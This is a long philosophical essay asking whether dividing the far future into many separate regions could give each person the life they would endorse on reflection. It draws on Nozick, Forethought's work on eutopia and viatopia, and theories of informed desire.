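# Could a world divided into separate regions give each person the life they would endorse on reflection?

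## The proposal and the six premises it rests on

Some writers on utopia propose dividing the long-term future into many regions, each with its own rules and way of life, and letting people live in whichever region suits them. Most others describe one good society and ask how people might reach it. Those who favor regions hope that every person could then have the life they would endorse on reflection, meaning the life they would approve of after becoming well informed and thinking it through by a process they accept. The idea comes from political philosophy, but much of the recent work on it comes from people who study space settlement and advanced AI, because those developments might make it feasible.

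Suppose three people have already reflected on how they want to live. Agnes wants to live in a contemplative religious order, with silence for most of the day, prayer at fixed hours and neighbours who keep the same rule, because she can't have silence on a loud street. Felix wants a city with a nonstop festival, where people try new music, new drugs, new kinds of household and eventually new kinds of body. Runa wants a wilderness with almost no technology, big enough to walk in for weeks, with a few companions and no engine within earshot.

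Suppose all three lived in one town. If the town adopted Agnes's rule, Felix would lose nearly everything he cares about, and Runa would have quiet but still live with a road and electric light. Under Felix's rules, Agnes could pray at three in the morning, but she would have to do it over the noise of a sound system. Runa's rules would close Felix's city and probably the order's heated infirmary. A sensible council would settle on quiet after eleven, a festival district and a nature reserve at the edge of town. Agnes would then have silence for only part of the night, Felix's parties would have to end at a set time, and Runa's reserve would be small enough to cross in an afternoon. None of the three would have the life they would endorse, although nobody had behaved badly.

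Permission to live a certain way is often not enough to live that way, because surroundings shape lives. The standard liberal reply, that the town needs hardly any rules and should let people do as they like so long as they harm no one, therefore falls short, as the blogger Scott Alexander explained in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). When Alexander was on a diet, colleagues kept leaving open boxes of doughnuts in the doctors' lounge, and the freedom to refuse one did not help much. Tobacco billboards injure no one directly, yet more people smoke where the billboards are. But if the town may ban anything with an indirect bad effect, every faction has a reason to fight for control of the rules, and the smaller factions lose. With separate regions, Agnes can have both permission to live as she wants and surroundings that support it, without having to defeat Felix.

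The three may agree about what is good. Agnes, for example, may like parties. But the blog post *What is Utopia?* (2016) points out that two people can both value family and career, rank them differently, and so want different worlds. More thought might not bring the three together either. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), from the research institute Forethought, compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who walk ten metres from the same spot are still close together, whatever directions they took, but after a hundred miles they may be far apart. On this picture, people agree as much as they do today partly because they have not yet reflected very much.

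The modern proposal starts with the philosopher Robert Nozick, who argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that utopia would be a framework in which people could found and join many kinds of community. Forty years later, Alexander described an archipelago of communities under one limited government. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy took the idea to its limit in *Personal Universes* (2019), proposing a simulated universe for each person so that nobody would have to merge everyone's values into a single AI system. In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) and its companion essay on convergence, Forethought asked how good the future would be if most people got what they wanted. Its *Viatopia* (2026) recommended aiming for an intermediate state of society that is on track for an excellent future, whatever that future turns out to be.

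In *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?*, Ramsahoye (2026) calls Nozick's idea arguably the closest thing to a consensus among the communities that write about life after advanced AI, and adds that few people have examined closely how it would work. Ramsahoye also treats viatopia as a descendant of Nozick's utopia, but the link is looser than that, because a viatopia could lead to a divided world or to something else.

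### Terms, and three scales

A region is any part of the world with its own rules and way of life. It can be a territory, a space habitat, a galaxy or a simulated world. A partition is an arrangement that keeps regions far enough apart for each to maintain its own rules and way of life. It doesn't have to block all contact, so Felix can write to Agnes if she wants letters. The common authority is whatever enforces the rules between regions. Nozick calls it the "framework", and Alexander calls it "UniGov". At a minimum, it stops one region from invading another.

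Two kinds of preference matter throughout. A self-regarding preference is about one's own life and the region one lives in. Agnes's wish for silent neighbours is self-regarding because the neighbours share her region. An other-regarding preference is about how people elsewhere live, or about the rules between regions. Agnes might want Felix's city to close, or Runa might want every forest on every planet left standing.

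A partition can satisfy people's preferences about their own lives, but by itself it does nothing for their preferences about anything else. Yampolskiy calls personal universes "strictly superior" for all agents except those who value other agents being worse served. That exception is too narrow, because it covers spiteful people but leaves out the probably larger group who can't be at peace while strangers suffer in another universe.

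Writers have proposed partitions at three very different scales, and an objection that is fatal at one of them can be trivial at another.

On Earth, the regions are communities, as in Nozick and Alexander. They share a fixed stock of land and one atmosphere, so smoke from one community drifts into the next. But a person who wants to leave can reach another community within a day.

Across space, the regions are planets, star systems or galaxies. In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine planets that govern themselves with little outside input, while large stretches of space accept a few constitutional ground rules for peaceful relations. Above the planets are levels of federation, which demand less the more territory they cover. There is plenty of room, since Forethought estimates that humanity could affect 20 billion galaxies. The essay *Stratified Utopia* adds that each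 kind of resource should go to the people whose values give it the most weight. Runa would keep her valley, and a distant galaxy she has no use for could go to someone who wants to create as many happy minds as possible and doesn't need that valley in particular. Distance would also do much to keep outsiders from entering a region. Ramsahoye calls the result "distance-secure diversity" and notes the drawback that an isolated region could hold on to bad values for thousands of years. Distance would also make it hard for a child who hates the region to leave.

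Simulated regions would eliminate the problem of smoke and most of the problem of distance, and even the laws of physics could differ between them. But every simulated region would depend on hardware outside it. Yampolskiy's list of open problems includes the security of that outer world and the conduct of the superintelligent system that would distribute its resources. A boat is enough to leave an oppressive island, but people could not leave a simulation without the cooperation of whoever runs the hardware.

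### The argument

The proposal rests on six premises.

1. Each person has a definite enough life that they would endorse on reflection.
2. Whether they have it depends only on their own region.
3. The other people whom that life needs would also choose to be there.
4. There are resources enough for all the regions.
5. People can find, enter and leave regions.
6. A common authority can keep the regions apart without denying anyone that life.

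The conclusion is that a partition could give each person the life they would endorse on reflection.

Agnes's case shows how the proposal follows from the premises. By premise 1, there is a life to aim at for her. By premise 2, we can describe a region that would give her this life whatever happens elsewhere. The region needs other nuns, and by premise 3 enough people would take those places voluntarily. By premise 4, the region can exist alongside everyone else's. By premise 5, Agnes and her companions can get into it. By premise 6, it can be kept going without the protection spoiling what it protects. The same argument works for Felix, whose city takes nothing from Agnes because her life depends only on her own region, and for Runa and anyone else.

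Much of the argument is needed to show that everyone could have the life they would endorse in the same world. It is much easier to believe that for each person there is some possible world in which they have such a life. Agnes, for example, could have one where she arranges the whole planet as she likes. But this doesn't imply the stronger claim, just as each runner in a race might win but they can't all win. Premises 2, 3, 4 and 6 support the stronger claim by ruling out, in order, conflicts over how others live, who has to be where, materials, and the policing of the whole arrangement.

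Any of the six premises can fail, as the same three people show. Agnes might remain torn between the order and a marriage however long she reflects, in which case there is no definite life to give her. She might be unable to find peace while Felix's city exists. Felix might need an adoring crowd that nobody, on reflection, would want to be part of. Agnes's order and a rival one might need the same holy hill. Runa might have a daughter who would be far happier in the city but has never heard of it. And an authority that can stop a raid on Runa's valley may need satellites to see the raiders coming, which would put technology back in her sky.

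How much harm a failure does depends on which premise fails. If Agnes can't make up her mind, only she loses, and the partition still works for Felix and Runa. But everybody loses if she can't bear the city and gathers an army. A single exception makes it false that each person gets a life they would endorse, though the proposal may still have value. The premises are sufficient but not necessary, since a person might get such a life through luck or bargaining even where one of them fails.

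The premises can also conflict with one another. Ramsahoye sorts possible futures by how well each culture holds together and how easily people and ideas cross between regions. With weak cultures and open borders, one expansionist culture can spread until the regions are all alike. With strong cultures and closed borders, each region keeps its character, but its inhabitants can't leave. Having few visitors makes it easier to preserve Agnes's order but harder to help Runa's daughter. Because an arrangement that strongly satisfies premise 5 may weaken premise 2, the proposal has to show that all six premises can hold in the same arrangement.

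### Could, would, and best

Even if all six hold, the argument shows only that everyone *could* have such a life. Two stronger claims often travel with it.

One premise is that everyone would in fact have the life they would endorse on reflection. For that, the people with power would have to set up the partition, and the people inside it would have to choose what they endorse over what merely tempts them. Neither is safe to assume. Forethought warns that resources in space could go to whoever grabs them first, and that the first generation able to fix its values permanently might do so before it has reflected on them. Goldstein and Salib are less worried about the first risk. They argue that early holdings need not last, because trade moves resources towards those who value them most. Rockefeller and Carnegie built enormous leads in oil and steel, they note, but neither Standard Oil nor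 U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. This is a fair reply about who ends up owning resources, but it doesn't address whether the owners have thought carefully about their values. Alexander's doughnut example also applies here, since Agnes, given a free ticket to anywhere, may visit Felix's city for a weekend and stay for thirty years, even if she would not endorse that life on reflection.

The other claim is that the result would be the *best* future, or close to it. Forethought describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people, all wonderfully happy, free to do almost anything harmless and able to choose among many groups and cultures. It asks how this compares with the best feasible future, defined as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A near-best future has at least 90% of that value, and a "mostly-great" one at least 50%. These values are set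 by comparing gambles, so a future falls below 50% if a coin toss between the best feasible future and near-term extinction would be better than having that future for certain.

Forethought denies that the common-sense utopia is mostly great, which sounds almost perverse by this measure, and it grants that its view is not intuitively obvious. Its case rests on flaws that the inhabitants would have no reason to complain about. The population might be a tiny fraction of what it could have been, and people who never exist can't object. Or the whole society might run on digital minds that it treats as property. But if digital minds are persons, "each person" includes them, and the partition has already failed to give each person the life they would endorse. The first flaw could remain even if the partition succeeded, because every person who exists could have exactly the life they endorse and,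 on some moral views, most of the possible value would still be lost.

A partition may also fall short by its own inhabitants' standards. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes a case in which a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulated copies of themselves or with something they all value. Filling it with copies serves each owner's personal interest, but they would all be better off if everyone switched to what they all value.

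## Why many futures might be better than one, and what might be lost

Agnes, Felix and Runa can't all have the lives they want in one town, but that alone doesn't show that the long-term future should contain many regions. A single well-run society might come close enough to what nearly everyone wants, or it might be better in some respect that matters more than matching each person's life to what they want. The four main arguments for many futures rest on different premises, so a reader can reject one argument and still accept the others.

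### Four arguments for variety

One argument is that good lives differ too much for any single arrangement to be best for all. Nozick asked his readers to imagine one society that would be ideal for Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Gandhi, the baseball manager Casey Stengel, the anarchist Emma Goldman and their own parents. Would it be urban or rural? Would it have marriage, private property or a shared religion? He found it incredible that one set of answers could be best for all of them.

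The argument needs two premises, which Nozick distinguished. The first is that people's best lives differ, or at least that many different lives tie for best. The second is that those lives differ so much that no one kind of community suits them all. The second is easier to attack, because a chess player and a swimmer can live different lives happily on the same street. But Agnes and Felix can't, because each needs the whole street to be a certain way.

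Shared values don't remove the problem, as the example of family and career showed, because no society can provide every good at once. The Fraser Institute's *A Framework for Utopia* (2023), a guide to this part of Nozick's book, traces that impossibility to the differences between people. That seems to be only half the explanation, since a person alone on a planet would still have to choose between a safe life and an adventurous one. Differences between people then lead them to make that choice in different ways.

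Nozick admitted that the number of real communities would be limited, so most people would get only an approximate fit. But even a few regions would help a lot. Suppose people differ only in how much silence they want, and their wishes range evenly from 0 to 24 hours a day. In a single society with twelve quiet hours, the average gap between what people want and what they get would be six hours. Four regions, with 3, 9, 15 and 21 quiet hours, would reduce the average gap to an hour and a half, and eight would reduce it by only another 45 minutes. People differ in many ways at once, however. If ten such matters are important to them and each needs four settings for a good fit, covering every combination would take 4<sup>10</sup> kinds of region, or about a million. So this argument easily supports having several regions, but regions could fit everyone closely only if there were room for an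 enormous number of them.

The argument from ignorance would hold even if people were all alike and one kind of society were best for everybody, because somebody would still have to find out which one. Nozick compared two ways of doing so. With a design device, people work out what the best society would be and then build it. With a filter device, they start with many candidates and reject the ones that fail. Filtering usually takes less knowledge, because people can often recognise a bad society without being able to describe the best one. Nozick asked readers to imagine cavemen meeting to settle the ideal society for all time, and to consider whether their reasons for smiling at the cavemen don't also apply to themselves.

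In his framework, people filter communities by living in them and leaving or altering the ones they don't like. Some communities empty out, while others grow and attract imitators. Design still has a role, because any group, whether monks or libertines, can propose a plan for a community. As the surviving communities improve, people expect more from a new one, so the filter gets stricter. People also keep records, so they can retry a failed idea when conditions change, which biological evolution can't easily do with a lost mutation.

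This argument assumes that living in a society teaches people things they couldn't learn by planning it, that residents can tell when their society is bad, and that they can leave. I worry about the second assumption least in Felix's case and most when the victims aren't the ones choosing.

Nozick's filter removes whatever drives residents away, but a society can still be terrible for beings who can't leave. Forethought points out that humans slaughter some 200 million chickens a day, and that chickens can't organise or strike. A region where people stayed for the excellent schools would easily pass the filter, even if its farms were horrible for the animals.

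Variety might also limit the damage from a moral mistake that a whole society shares. Suppose any society has a 70% chance of getting some crucial question wrong, such as how to treat digital minds, and that a wrong answer makes its territory worthless. If one society covers everything, there is a 70% chance that everything is worthless. If a hundred equal regions decide independently, about 30 get it right, and the chance that all hundred fail is roughly 3 in 10<sup>16</sup>. The expected total is 30% of the possible value in both cases, but having many regions nearly eliminates the risk of losing everything and leaves good examples for others to copy.

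That calculation depends on the regions making their mistakes independently, and history gives reason to doubt that they would. Forethought observes that most people since the agricultural revolution have lived in societies with some combination of slavery, the subjugation of women and brutal punishment, and that often even the victims didn't see that these were wrong. Many of those societies made the same mistakes despite having little or no contact with one another.

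The calculation also assigns a failed region a value of zero. If a failed region is worse than nothing, a varied world will almost certainly contain some terrible places, whereas a single society has a 30% chance of containing none. Someone who mainly wants to avoid terrible places might therefore prefer to risk a single society.

The remaining argument is about peace, and it doesn't require agreement about what is good. Nozick distinguished three kinds of utopian. Imperialistic utopians would force everyone into their preferred pattern. Missionary utopians want everyone to adopt it, but only by persuasion. Existential utopians just want it to exist somewhere for those who would like it. Missionary and existential utopians can both support a partition, although rival missionaries have incompatible expectations, since each expects to win everyone over.

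Even imperialists may settle for part of a territory if war would destroy enough of its value. Suppose two sides each value the whole territory at 100, and a war would destroy a fifth of that value. Half the territory is worth 50 for certain, while a war is worth 80 multiplied by the chance of winning. A side that cares only about the average result will prefer half unless it thinks its chance of winning is above 62.5%. The argument fails when both sides are that confident, or when one side can get more by making threats. Ramsahoye thinks an expansionist culture might accept a region because something is better than nothing, but warns that its agreement could be a deception.

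Two sides can sometimes do better than an even split. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* imagines a dispute between deep ecologists, who care about wild nature, and animal welfarists, who want to reduce the suffering of wild animals. Fighting gives each side an expected value of 50. If the welfarists use only the methods that interfere least with what the ecologists value, each side gets 60 for certain. That gain comes from combining the two ideals, so a partition that only separated the groups would not produce it.

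### The case against settling for a pleasant, varied future

These arguments compare many regions with one, but they don't establish how good a world of many regions would be. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, gives the strongest reason to think such a world could fall far short of what was possible. Its main example, the common-sense utopia, already includes much of what a partition is meant to provide. People choose freely among groups and cultures, bargaining has replaced war, Earth is a natural paradise, and animals suffer very little.

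The essay measures the value of futures by comparing gambles, with extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1. It accepts that, if its thesis is right, people should prefer a 60–40 gamble between a near-best future and extinction to a guarantee of any one of many futures that seem truly wonderful. The method applies only to moral views that can rank every pair of gambles consistently, so it leaves out anyone who thinks some futures can't be compared.

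Several flaws the essay considers apply directly to partition. When groups pursue different ways of life, some people may live short, natural lives while others live for ages in enhanced or digital form. If inequality is bad in itself, letting Runa keep her valley adds to the problem. Residents of a region may also be entirely content while acting on a mistaken theory of wellbeing. A region full of machines in constant bliss would be nearly worthless if autonomy and growth are essential to a good life, while a region of rich, striving human lives would be a tremendous waste if only pleasant experience counts.

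The essay models the value of a future as the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, each scored between 0 and 1, so one flaw could remove most of the value. A future with nine perfect scores and one score of 0.1 has an average score of 0.91 but a value of only 0.1. Ten factors at 0.8 each give 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.11, and ten at 0.9 give about 0.35. Reaching a value of one half takes about 0.93 on every factor.

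Forethought's illustration has five factors, each with a score equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average future then has a value of about 0.03, while a future at the 75th percentile has 0.034 and one at the 99.9th percentile has 0.48. The average future therefore has between 6% and 7% of the value of the exceptionally good one at the 99.9th percentile.

The figure of 0.11 for ten factors is less bad than it looks, because it is a share of perfection, while the essay measures futures against what is feasible. If ten scores varied at random in the same way, only about one future in nine thousand would have a value above 0.107. A future that scored 0.8 on every factor would therefore be at roughly the 99.99th percentile, where the essay's definition puts the best feasible future, so it would count as near-best. The example supports pessimism only if people could, with luck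 and effort, raise almost every factor close to 1.

Typical futures still do badly in the ten-factor version, with an average value of about 0.001. Real factors probably aren't independent, since a society wise enough to treat digital minds well may also be wise about other things. If all ten scores always moved together, the average value would rise to about 0.09, which is still a small fraction of the best future's value.

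### How value grows with resources

The essay has another argument that doesn't depend on multiplying factors. A value system is linear in resources if twice the resources are always twice as good. Total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, is the usual example. On such a view, with 20 billion galaxies within reach, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. The common-sense utopia, which the essay treats as confined to the solar system, would achieve far less.

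Filling all the galaxies wouldn't be enough either, because the resources would also have to go to the right use. Forethought expects a few uses to produce far more value per unit of resources than almost all the others, just as a few cities are far larger than most. As evidence about experiences, it cites a survey in which more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. The survey is weak evidence about minds that nobody has built yet. But the argument can work with even weaker evidence, because anyone who only suspects that the best uses are vastly better should still give that possibility a lot of weight when averaging over the possibilities.

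Suppose a partition gives a thousand groups equal shares of the universe, and each group has a linear value system with its own idea of the best use of matter. Unless the groups can trade or some regions happen to produce what others value, each group would judge the future to be about 0.1% as good as it could have been. Its own region would be run exactly as it wished, but it would regard nearly all the universe as wasted.

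A natural reply is that value has an upper limit. Once there are enough flourishing lives, perhaps more of them add little, and a future could get close to the maximum with a small part of the available resources. Such views are called bounded, and they offer the best defense of the claim that the common-sense utopia is nearly ideal.

Forethought thinks most views on which value has an upper limit won't help. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, which probably contains a vast number of alien civilisations, then humanity can affect only a tiny part of the total. Over such a small range, the curve relating what humanity adds to total value is almost straight, so the view behaves like a linear one in practice.

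If the limit applies only to the difference humanity makes, a future's value depends heavily on how the view combines good and bad things. One method counts them separately, with a limit on each. Suppose that one star system's worth of good things gets more than halfway to the upper limit, and that one star system's worth of bad things gets equally far towards the lower one. If splendid societies filled the 10<sup>22</sup> stars within reach, except for one star system of misery, the good things would reach their limit. But the misery would take away more than half of the maximum, so the future as a whole wouldn't even be mostly great. With that many independently run regions, at least one bad one seems very likely.

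The other method subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limit. This makes a great future easy to reach, and a partition with some bad regions could qualify. But if a million galaxies of suffering existed alongside just enough good galaxies to bring the total to zero, adding one pleasant star system would make the whole a mostly-great future. Forethought finds this implausible. Someone who finds the linear view's indifference to a hundred billion wonderful lives even harder to accept could reasonably disagree.

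People who are unsure which view is right can average the scores that the views give a future. In one of the essay's examples, a person gives equal credence to one unbounded view and two bounded ones. The common-sense utopia scores 0.0001 on the unbounded view and 0.8 on each of the others, for an average of 0.53, so it just qualifies as mostly great. But this average assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future is the same size on all three views. Forethought objects that, on this method, the discovery in the 1920s that the universe was over a billion times larger than people had thought should have cut the unbounded view's weight to less than a billionth of what it had been. The comparisons Forethought finds more plausible give the unbounded view more influence, though it draws no firm conclusion from them.

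### What the opposing case leaves standing

The product model can't represent a future much worse than extinction, because its scores run from 0 to 1 and their product can't be negative. A future that spread torture or animal suffering across galaxies could be that bad. Allowing negative scores doesn't fix this, because two negative scores would multiply into a positive one. Harms need to enter the calculation in some other way, and including them makes the outlook worse and may change the priorities. For example, giving humanity more power can do harm if the future might be worse than extinction, but it looks safe in a model whose worst outcome is zero.

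A future that achieves only a small fraction of the best also needn't be bleak. In Forethought's *Better Futures*, MacAskill puts the chance of surviving this century above 80% but expects a surviving future to be less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. His estimate of that value used to be below 1%, and he later settled on 5% to 10%. These low numbers don't imply misery, because they compare the future with an extraordinarily high standard. The common-sense utopia would be far better than the present world even if it were only 0.0001 times as good as the best feasible future, and the joy of the people in it would be just as real. The low score might not matter at all for the narrower question of whether each person could have a life they would endorse on reflection.

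It matters more to people who worry that private utopias would waste resources. Most people wouldn't design their world to produce the most wellbeing per unit of energy. Felix's city, for example, would devote a lot of resources to fireworks. A utilitarian could therefore see Yampolskiy's personal universes as a huge missed opportunity.

How much is lost depends on the share of resources these worlds take up. If all the private utopias fitted inside the Milky Way, a linear value system would lose only one 20-billionth of the total. If their owners claimed every galaxy, it could lose nearly everything. Forethought offers some weak evidence that very rich people give little to others. A 5% return on the world's billionaire wealth would be about $800 billion a year, and Forethought puts billionaire philanthropy at around $50 billion, or 6% of that. But billionaires today can still find things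 to buy for themselves, and it is hard to know whether the owner of a galaxy would behave the same way.

### A stage or an end state

If most futures miss most of the possible value, and nobody knows which ones don't, choosing a final arrangement now would be reckless. MacAskill's essay *Viatopia* (Forethought, January 2026) recommends aiming for a good intermediate position instead. Similarly, a teenager who doesn't know what career to choose can still see that an education will keep options open.

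MacAskill contrasts this with two other approaches. Utopians choose an ideal and aim straight for it, and their descendants have usually found the ideal repellent. "Protopians" (the futurist Kevin Kelly's term) deal with the most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill sees a lot in favour of that, but expects superintelligent AI to bring so many huge problems at once that people will need a larger aim to rank them by.

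The philosopher John Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill suggests that societies have primary goods too, including material abundance, scientific knowledge, low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war. A viatopia would have these goods. It would also keep many different futures possible, help people reflect on their values, and be stable enough that nobody could easily overturn it. MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord have promoted one version, the "long reflection", a safe period for debating what a good life is.

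A partition could be part of a viatopia. Regions would try different ways of life, people could compare the results, and no single view would take control before anyone had examined it properly. A partition meant as a permanent end state would be a very different proposal, though the two might look identical for the first few centuries. They would differ in the terms on which each region held its resources and in whether later generations could redraw the boundaries.

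Some arguments for variety support permanent regions more strongly than others. If people's best lives will always differ, that is a reason to keep the regions separate permanently. The argument from ignorance supports permanence less, because a filter that works should eventually remove some of the candidates. Nozick allowed that the filter might leave only one pattern, provided everyone chose it voluntarily. The argument from peace is the hardest to reconcile with a temporary partition. Agnes's order might give up its claim to the rest of the world in return for a secure valley, but it has much less reason to do so if a vote in 500 years could take the valley away. A partition that everyone knows is temporary may therefore fail to prevent fighting.

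Permanence has a serious drawback, since it would preserve bad societies along with good ones. Ramsahoye describes a stable mixture of utopias and dystopias in which neither kind can spread. Even if every region were good, Ramsahoye sees a lesser failure in "perpetual pluralism", where variety lasts forever and no process of reflection and selection improves it. Outsiders have sometimes ended practices that a society would have kept. Ramsahoye's example is the East India Company's ban on widow burning in India, and Forethought notes that many countries abolished slavery under pressure from Britain. Imperial powers also used their strength to do a great deal of harm, but a strict rule against interference would have blocked both reforms.

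Nozick's framework offers a partial answer, since each community must win and keep the voluntary support of its members. A cruel region would lose people to kinder ones if its members knew about the alternatives and could leave. Ramsahoye would make freedom of exit and entry a minimum standard, and would allow targeted, non-violent intervention against a region that trapped its members. The article also treats a divided world as one stage in a sequence that begins with viatopia, moves to a balance between many cultures, and possibly, much later, leads to a voluntary synthesis of them all.

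How urgently the bad regions need attention depends on the moral view. On a linear view, one cruel region among a million equally large good ones barely changes the total, unless its cruelty is extreme. On a view that counts harms separately and sets a low limit on the value of good things, that one region could cancel most of the good in the others. People who hold the second view have a strong reason to want a common authority that can close such a region. But Agnes has a strong reason to fear that authority, because her rule of silence might look cruel to an inspector from Felix's city.

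## What it takes to endorse a life on reflection

An inspector who thought Agnes's rule cruel could be wrong about her, because the proposal is concerned with whether Agnes herself would endorse living under it on reflection. Premise 1 assumes that this question has a definite enough answer for her and for everyone else.

Endorsing a life is different from wanting it and from being satisfied while living it. Suppose Felix could spend his thirties in any of three ways. He wants to front a band. He would be happiest day to day running the sound desk in someone else's club, because he likes company and, though he doesn't know it yet, hates people staring at him. But if he knew exactly what each life would be like and thought about it carefully, he would choose to write music alone in a rented room, even with most of it going badly, because he would rather have made one good thing than have enjoyed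 his evenings.

Philosophers have built theories of wellbeing on all three attitudes. Sumner (1996) describes a form of hedonism on which a life goes well for someone if and only if they experience it, or its main ingredients, as agreeable or satisfying. That view favours the sound desk. It also counts contentment fully even when somebody has produced it by manipulation, and Nozick's model has the same gap.

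Satisfaction can also mean a judgement about one's life as a whole, such as the score out of ten that people give their lives in a survey. Plant (2025), in *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, argues that theories based on such judgements are indistinguishable from a desire theory that counts only desires about one's whole life. Felix could enjoy every evening at the sound desk and still score his life at four, because he wanted to be on the stage. Plant also holds that life satisfaction theories are the only ones on which people decide for themselves what makes their lives go well. Endorsement on reflection preserves part of this, since only Felix decides, but the Felix who decides is hypothetical and knows things that the actual Felix doesn't. The proposal therefore needs an account of who this better-informed person is and why the actual Felix should care what he thinks.

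### The ideal adviser

Actual desires are a poor guide to what is good for people. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. People can also fail to want what would be good for them, as when someone who would love pineapple has no wish to try it.

An obvious fix is to count what people would want for themselves if they had all the relevant information, but acquiring that information can change a person too much. In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) imagines a labourer with little education whose informed self has learned mathematics and loves proving theorems. The informed self wants to spend the day on a hard problem, but doing so would not benefit the labourer.

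The philosopher Peter Railton avoided this problem in *Moral Realism* (1986) by treating the informed self as an adviser. He imagines a version of a person, A, who has complete information about A's body, mind, history and circumstances, has unlimited powers of imagination, and makes no errors in reasoning about how to reach A's goals. Railton calls this version A+. He ranks A's options by what A+ would want to want if A+ had to step back into A's actual position. A+'s wishes depend on facts about A and A's circumstances. Those facts make something good for A, and the wishes are only a way of detecting them.

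Railton's example is Lonnie, who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed version of Lonnie, knows that Lonnie is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, despite knowing how unpleasant Lonnie would find them. Tad, a traveller in the same condition, happens to want clear fluids, drinks them and perks up, while Lonnie stays listless. Their beliefs about milk don't explain this difference, which is why Railton thinks there are real facts about what is good for a person.

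Agnes-Plus would know what forty years of silence would do to Agnes, how a marriage would have turned out, and how the cold chapel would feel in her seventies. If Agnes-Plus would still want to want the order if she were in Agnes's position, the order is the right region for Agnes. Railton's account fits a varied world well because he allows that several lives may tie for best and warns that some people may need rather unappetising things to flourish. Regions therefore don't all have to match an approved list of good lives.

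The philosopher David Enoch asked why informed desires should count for more than actual ones, using an analogy that Sobel discusses. People check the batteries in a watch because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, there would be nothing to correct. Similarly, if Agnes's desires are what make the order good for her, it seems odd to correct them before consulting them.

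Sobel replies that an uninformed desire is for the thing as the person imagines it, not as it is. If Agnes wants to join the order because she pictures a long holiday with singing, she wants a place that doesn't exist. Accurate information lets her desires respond to the real order, and those desires can then settle whether it is good for her. This is a convincing reason to give people accurate previews of the regions they might join. But it justifies only the part of reflection that consists of learning what the options are like, and someone who knows that perfectly well can still be torn between two of them.

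### Whether one mind can compare many lives

Sobel himself argued in 1994 that nobody could have complete information of this kind. His example was a first kiss. To know what all of a person's possible first kisses would be like, an adviser would have to experience each of them as a first kiss, which is impossible after the first. The same goes for much of what Agnes needs to know. Part of living contentedly under a rule may be never having lived any other way, and an adviser who had just spent a decade in Felix's city couldn't find out what that is like.

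The adviser could perhaps forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel considered this too, but it only postpones the problem. Agnes-Plus would then remember both loving silence more than anything and finding it unbearable. She would have to weigh those memories from some point of view, and each life she is comparing has given her a different one.

Connie Rosati's 1995 paper developed a similar objection, which Norlin (1995) explains by contrasting the choice of a life with the choice of an ice cream flavor. Someone can try licorice and then peach without becoming a different person. But choosing whether to become attentive to other people's feelings or stay stubbornly blind to them means choosing which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that they would have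 no personality left on which to base a preference.

Rosati also doubted that people have any reason to listen to an adviser like this. To understand how a blunt person's remarks hurt her friends, the adviser has to empathise with them. If the blunt person has no empathy herself, she may not care what this empathetic version of herself wants for her, much as a person who hates chocolate can ignore the cravings of an imaginary self who is obsessed with it. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers that people's ideals are among their motivations. A blunt woman who wishes she were kinder therefore has a reason to take the advice, although one who is proud of her bluntness still doesn't.

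Shemmer adds that the adviser needs some standard for giving advice. A man may want his neighbour to sweep their shared path more often, but that shows only what would suit the man. A person's informed self could likewise want leisure for itself and hard labour for the actual person. Railton presumably expects the adviser to be on the person's side, but that means wanting what is good for the person, which is what the account is meant to define. Zhuang (2025) similarly concludes that the account either gives people no reason to care about the adviser's wishes or is circular.

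The problem is harder when the facts leave room for choice. In one of Shemmer's cases, a man's informed self converts to a religion, which the evidence permits but doesn't require. The informed self now wants the actual man to convert too, but the actual man, on hearing this, can reasonably decline. Shemmer considers four readings of Railton's account and finds only one coherent and definite. On that reading, the informed self's wishes must take account of what the actual person could reasonably do. Shemmer argues that even this reading conflicts with ordinary judgements about wellbeing.

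These objections count less against the proposal than against Railton's definition. Finding a region for Agnes doesn't require ranking every possible life, so her adviser needn't know what it is like to be a Mongol archer. Norlin points out that Rosati shows how hard it is to imagine an all-knowing adviser, but doesn't show that one is impossible. He also notes that her arguments don't apply to accounts that require only as much knowledge as the person is capable of having. Sobel, despite his own objections, still considers informed-desire accounts the most plausible available. Premise 1 may require only an adviser who has learned what Agnes could learn and is still recognisably Agnes. But the adviser's verdict may then depend on which things she learned and how learning them changed her.

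### Experiences that change what people value

The philosopher L. A. Paul examined such changes in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences, such as tasting durian for the first time, teach people something they could not have learned any other way. Some also change what people care about most. Having a child can do both. In Paul's best-known example, becoming a vampire would also do both, and all your friends have become vampires and love it, but they tell you that no human can understand why.

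On the textbook account of rational choice, a person estimates how good each outcome would be, weights each estimate by the outcome's probability and picks the option with the highest total. Suppose Runa is considering one of the new bodies that people try in Felix's city. Staying in the valley scores 8 out of 10 by her present values and the new body scores 2, but by the values she would have after the change, staying scores 3 and the new body 9. Both sets of values would be sincere, yet they favour opposite choices. She also can't check the 9 beforehand, because she couldn't imagine the experience well enough to score it without first undergoing the change.

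Runa could ask people who have already changed. If 95 out of 100 are glad they did it, that is good evidence that she would be glad too. But we would expect the same result whether people had discovered something wonderful or the procedure had simply made them approve of it. Paul suggests that people facing such choices can ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become. That may be a sensible way to decide, but it doesn't establish beforehand which life Runa would endorse.

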